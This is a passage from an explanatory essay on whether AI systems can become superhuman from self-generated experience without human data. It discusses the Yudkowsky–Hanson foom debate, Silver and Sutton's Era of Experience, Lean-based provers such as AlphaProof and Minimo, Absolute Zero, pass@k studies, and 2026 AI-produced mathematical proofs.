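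Bratko raises two further limits. The first is that board games are small compared with the worlds that biologists, chemists and physicists study, despite their astronomical numbers of positions. Size alone now looks like the weaker of his points, given what self-play has since achieved in Stratego. The other is that AlphaZero cannot explain what it has learned. Bratko refers to three standards that the computer scientist Donald Michie set for machine learning in 1988:

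- A system meets the weak standard if it improves with experience.
- To meet the strong standard, it must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- To meet the ultra-strong standard, people must be able to use that statement to improve their own performance.

AlphaZero meets only the weak standard. Schut and colleagues later pursued Michie's final aim when they tried to help grandmasters improve by studying AlphaZero's moves, but they used example positions and never had an explicit statement of the ideas.

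### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether an AI could improve itself so fast that a single project would overtake the rest of the world, an outcome nicknamed "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected progress to come from many tools and pieces of knowledge spread across many organisations.

Yudkowsky returned to the debate in MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), where he takes DeepMind's program as evidence for his side because it was simple, did better without accumulated human skills, and improved very quickly. He also points out that one laboratory had pulled far ahead without buying specialised components from suppliers. He thinks the only reason others could not copy the program immediately was that they lacked Google's chips, DeepMind's expertise in making existing ideas work, or both.

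Hanson replied that a single capable program relying mainly on one simple tool is weak evidence of how complex a powerful, broad system has to be. He argued that the best evidence is the complexity of systems that are powerful and broad, arguably including the human brain. He suggested looking at the most powerful and broadest artificial systems available, even if they fall far short, until ones that are truly powerful and broad exist.

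Hanson's caution seems right, and the fact that Go is a closed world is a further reason for it. AlphaGo Zero could discard human knowledge of Go because it could rediscover anything useful by playing. Human knowledge of medicine or geography includes records of what people saw, and a program that discarded those records could not recover them by computation alone. Yudkowsky's low opinion of accumulated human skill fits a game in which people were poor searchers, but it does not extend to accumulated observations.

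DeepMind's lead did not last long either, as others soon rebuilt the method. But Yudkowsky had allowed for temporary obstacles, and he says most of his original argument was about self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero did not change its own learning method, so it is weak evidence about self-improvement for either side.

### Schaul's language games

Schaul's conditions for improvement in a closed system were faithful feedback, broad coverage and enough computing resources. For systems that work in language, he proposes "language games", a term he borrows from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. He uses it to mean a set of rules for an exchange in words that ends with a score. Examples include debates, negotiations and role-play. A system could play huge numbers of these games with itself, which would supply both new data and feedback. Schaul considers this almost true by definition, because any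 interaction that produces data and has a usable score counts as a language game.

The proposal makes it easy to produce a score, but a score is useful only if it tracks something people care about. In a debate, the winner is the side that persuades the judge, and the judge may be wrong. A system that negotiates only with itself may become excellent at negotiating with its own copies, as DORA did in Diplomacy. Schaul's first condition, that feedback be true to the goal, rules out these failures, but language games do not by themselves guarantee that a system meets it. For questions about the outside world, somebody would have to build the facts into the game.

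### A bet on simulated experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, expects learning from experience to go far beyond games. In April 2025 he and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a paper on what they call the "Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*, they predict that AI agents will acquire superhuman abilities mainly by learning from experience, and that this experience will eventually far exceed the human data used to train today's systems. The agents would use world models, internal simulations that predict the effects of their actions, and would keep adapting to their surroundings for months or years.

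Silver and Sutton are replying to people who think that machines can only recombine what humans have written. They are not defending closed systems, because an agent that adapts to its surroundings is observing them. They can therefore accept that facts about the world have to come from the world, but they disagree with the sceptics about whether human records are the best source of those facts.

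Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. The company wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge for itself, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, without training on human data or imitating people. It would learn from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it".

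Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in Europe. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on new Nvidia processors. By September it had recruited six senior people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar.

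None of this is evidence that the method works. According to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária* (2026), the company had no established commercial product when it raised the money. It appears not to have published a technical result since. The case for the method still rests mainly on what Silver's earlier programs did in games.

A simulated world is also limited by what its builders know. If they write the laws of mechanics into it, an agent could learn to walk or throw in it and might find techniques no engineer has thought of, much as AlphaZero found new moves in chess. But the agent could not discover that the builders had one of the laws wrong, or learn how real people behave if the simulated people behave differently.

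Sutton, who has since founded another company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, is sceptical of simulators. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the page for a podcast interview, summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that every approximation of it needs constant updating. They also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, Silver's superlearner would have to keep learning after it left its builders' simulated world, and could do so only as fast as the real world supplies experience.

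## Mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer

Formal mathematics is the closest thing to a board game outside games, because a learner can gain experience without interacting with the real world. Once mathematicians have fixed their axioms and rules of inference, a program can check every step of a proof, so the learner can try out steps about as freely as AlphaZero tries out moves.

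The checker in most of this work is Lean, a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs. Suppose addition has two rules, n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m), where S(m) is the number after m. A proof that 0 + n = n for every n goes like this:

1. The prover chooses induction. Lean replaces the goal with two new ones. One is 0 + 0 = 0. The other is 0 + S(m) = S(m), with permission to assume that 0 + m = m.
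2. The prover applies the first rule to 0 + 0 = 0, and Lean removes that goal.
3. The prover uses the second rule to turn 0 + S(m) into S(0 + m), and the assumption to turn that into S(m). No goals remain, so the proof is complete.

Lean rejects any invalid step, and the prover can go back and try another. It therefore does the job of AlphaZero's simulator.

Other features of chess are missing in mathematics. Self-play gives a chess program an opponent of its own strength, but a prover that chose its steps at random and had only a list of hard theorems would prove none of them and learn nothing. A chess position also usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a step in a proof can introduce any number, formula or auxiliary statement, so the possible steps are unlimited.

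Every chess game also ends, but a search for a proof may not. If the axioms are strong enough for arithmetic, no program can calculate the proof length at which it is safe to stop searching. Such a program could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to that length, and Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. For example, the usual axioms of set theory do not settle whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Chaitin's theorem gives infinitely many other examples.

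In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) add a difference between chess and mathematics that they think people often neglect. The rules of chess fix the starting position and the aim, but the axioms of mathematics do not determine which statements are worth trying to prove. A proof checker meets Schaul's condition that feedback be true to the goal, but somebody still has to supply the goals.

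### AlphaProof

People set the goals for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. The company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the system as a language model combined with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. *Nature* published a fuller account in November 2025.

The search resembles AlphaZero's, with partial proofs in place of positions and Lean's proof steps, called tactics, in place of moves. *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, describes one important change the search needs. When a tactic splits a goal into several, as induction does, the search passes back the value of the hardest one, as if an opponent had chosen which goal to test. It does this because every goal must be proved for the proof to be complete.

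To get enough problems, DeepMind trained a version of Gemini, Google's language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that these ranged from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions, and puts AlphaProof's general training set at 80 million problems. A mistranslated problem can still be useful, because Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, even if that statement differs from the original problem. AlphaProof also tries to disprove each statement, so it can learn from false ones too. The language model trains on every proof that Lean accepts, then helps find harder proofs. Because the problems run from easy to very hard, some are always just within the system's ability, which partly makes up for the lack of an opponent.

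When AlphaProof cannot solve a problem by search alone, it generates variations and trains on them until it can solve the original. DeepMind used this method during the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program, solved the geometry problem, and neither program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. This was not superhuman, and the programs had easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean by hand. The programs solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others, whereas contestants had a total of nine hours. AlphaProof had also spent weeks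 before the competition proving or disproving millions of problems.

AlphaProof started with far more human material than AlphaZero did. Its language model had already learned from existing text, people had written the million problems, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, is the work of many volunteers. Google DeepMind says AlphaProof would not have been possible without them. Nature Asia (2025) reports that the researchers also note that it has trouble with some other kinds of difficult problem.

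Similar systems soon did better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 olympiad by combining a tree search with a component that reasons informally. Two other systems solved all twelve problems from the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates, with proofs in Lean.

### Starting from the axioms alone

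Poesia and colleagues tried to train a program, Minimo, without human examples. It starts with random weights and the axioms of one small field: propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), the arithmetic of whole numbers, or group theory, which studies operations that can be undone. A single neural network proposes statements to prove and guides a tree search for their proofs.

A random network would normally produce gibberish, so Minimo allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Most of the resulting statements are false or too hard to prove, and Minimo proves only 10 to 20 per cent of an initial batch. It learns from failed searches by using other results they derived. For example, a search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail but may derive 2 + 1 = 3, which the program then treats as if it had been the goal. Without this method, training drifted towards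 easy statements and stayed there.

The program also measures how hard each proof was for the current network. It labels the hardest tenth as hard and learns to propose more statements of that kind. Minimo uses this process in place of an opponent, because the exercises become harder as the prover improves.

The researchers ran five rounds of 200 statements in each field. Proofs of the statements that Minimo proposed became longer:

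| Field | Average number of steps, early to late | Longest proof, first round to last |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 to 5 | 4 to 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 to 4.21 | 5 to 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 to 3.35 | 4 to 7 |

Minimo also got better at proving human-chosen theorems it had not seen in training, 35 from a logic textbook and ten from a game that teaches Lean. Only the final version proved that S(n) + m = S(n + m), which requires induction on the right variable.

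These are beginners' exercises, and many of Minimo's harder statements are just longer. One of its late discoveries in group theory, where e is the element that changes nothing, is that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Poesia and colleagues trace this to the lack of lemmas. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms and cannot cite anything it has already proved, which can make a proof exponentially longer. A chess program can choose moves using a rough, learned estimate of how good a position is, but even a prover with equally good estimates has to write out every step of a proof.

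Minimo's axioms did not limit it, since the deep theorems of group theory follow from the same axioms. The experiment also used far less computation than AlphaZero's training, so it is weak evidence of what the method could do with more. The researchers think a program that could build its own library, and choose well from it, might be limited only by its computing power.

In plane geometry, a program that learned without human proofs has gone much further. According to Poesia and colleagues, the original AlphaGeometry generated its own training data, hundreds of millions of problems with solutions, using a solver that deduces everything it can from a set of geometric facts. DeepMind says AlphaGeometry's successor, whose language model was trained from scratch on even more generated data, could solve 83 per cent of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years. But geometry is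 unusual in having such a solver, which people designed for that field.

### A language model that sets its own programming exercises

Computer code offers another way to check answers, because a program and its input determine the output. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used this to let a language model write its own exercises. Each involves a program, an input and an output. The model may have to:

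- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that gives a certain output
- write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs.

Python runs the code to establish the right answer and to check the model's attempt. The researchers exclude programs whose output varies from one run to the next.

The model earns a reward of 1 for each correct answer. For setting an exercise, it earns 1 minus its average success rate over several attempts, or nothing if it always succeeds or always fails. An exercise it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in six earns 0.25. The reward favours exercises the model can only just do, much as self-play favours an evenly matched opponent.

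Zhao and colleagues started the process with one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. They then tested the models on standard programming and mathematics problems. The scores are average percentages.

| Starting model | Programming, before and after | Mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 28.5 to 31.6 | 3.4 to 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 3 billion | 51.2 to 54.9 | 18.8 to 26.5 |
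| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 56.6 to 61.6 | 23.9 to 39.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 60.0 to 63.6 | 20.2 to 43.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 overall, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. It led because it did fairly well at both mathematics and code. Several models trained on human mathematics problems beat it at mathematics, the best by almost seven points.

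The "zero" in the name refers only to this last stage of training. The language models Llama and Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics and code. Scores rose most in mathematics, although the exercises were all about programs. Predicting the output of short programs seems unlikely to teach competition mathematics to a model that knew none, so the practice probably helped the models use what they already knew.

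### New abilities or more reliable ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that explanation on models trained on problems with checkable answers. Several people, including Andrew Zhao, worked on both papers.

Their measure is called pass@k. A model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

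pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, a model solves A in 5 per cent of attempts and B in 2 per cent. After training, it solves A in 60 per cent of attempts and never solves B. These figures are invented, but they produce the pattern that Yue and colleagues found:

| Attempts per problem | Average score before training | Average score after training |
|---|---|---|
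| 1 | 3.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 29% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models overtook them on every mathematics test. On one of these tests, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts solved about 9 per cent more of the problems before training than after. The researchers conclude that this kind of training makes correct answers more likely but adds no new ways of reasoning, and may narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

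A model can reach a correct number by faulty reasoning, especially when it gets many attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On a set of school problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims instead that training can take a model beyond its starting abilities if the problems follow a planned progression, called a curriculum. Yue and colleagues do not rule this out. They tested the methods of the time on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and they expect that larger training runs and better exploration might produce new abilities.

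Part of the dispute repeats the old confusion over what it means for axioms to "contain" a theorem. With enough attempts, random typing would produce every proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. Any ability can therefore count as already present if k, the number of attempts, is large enough, so the size of k is what matters. The original language models needed at most about a thousand attempts at the problems in question. A chess player who picks at random among thirty legal moves each turn would find one particular sequence of forty winning moves about once in 10⁵⁹ games. AlphaZero's training therefore took it a very long way from random play, whereas the language models in this study started close to the answers because they had already learned from human writing.

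### OpenAI's manuscripts

In 2026 language models began to solve problems that mathematicians had not solved. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof. The company described the system as a general-purpose model without special training for mathematics. Quartz (2026) reported that in August OpenAI published solutions to ten more open problems, all with complete proofs in Lean.

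OpenAI announced a much larger release on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, then OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service, and they very roughly estimate the cost per result at $100 to $1,000. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

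About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. Human readers have to check the rest, and errors soon appeared. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two relied on, and that it revised fourteen more. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and thought seven were significant, and only one had a formal proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the proportion with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent in late November. It quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but some of the proofs to contain errors,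 possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve.

A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the reasoning, but Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

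In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team under Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof differs from the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen believes that the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. In that case the Lean proof is probably sound, but the human-readable proof in the paper has not been checked by a program.

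The other claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind most of particle physics. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, meaning that it has a consistent and exact definition. Five outside physicists compared the formal statement with the problem and said in November that they were satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The Lean code is about a million lines long, and the physicists did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, objects that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Checking the proof in Lean cannot settle this objection,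 because it concerns what OpenAI proved rather than the reasoning.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, on 23 November. The conjecture is that some quantities with simple algebraic definitions cannot be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that both proofs came with Lean code, and that Anthropic's passed three independently written checkers. No full review by human mathematicians was on record.

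### Superhuman mathematics without human examples

If at least the machine-checked results hold up, language models can now prove theorems that specialists failed to prove for decades, and can fairly be called superhuman in those areas. But they did not work from axioms alone. The Yang–Mills proof, for example, extends techniques that the mathematician Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s.

No published system has yet reached superhuman skill in mathematics or programming from axioms and a verifier, without human examples, as AlphaZero did in board games from the rules alone. Minimo started from axioms without human examples but proved only elementary theorems. AlphaGeometry learned without human proofs, but it worked only in geometry and relied on a solver that people had built for that field. AlphaProof, Absolute Zero and OpenAI's models were all first trained on human writing.

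Nobody appears to have tried Minimo's approach with anything like AlphaZero's computing power, so it is unknown whether such a system could become superhuman at mathematics. It would have to rediscover centuries of definitions and lemmas, which the axioms imply but would take an enormous search to find. It might also develop mathematics that people find pointless, because the axioms contain no information about which theorems people care about.
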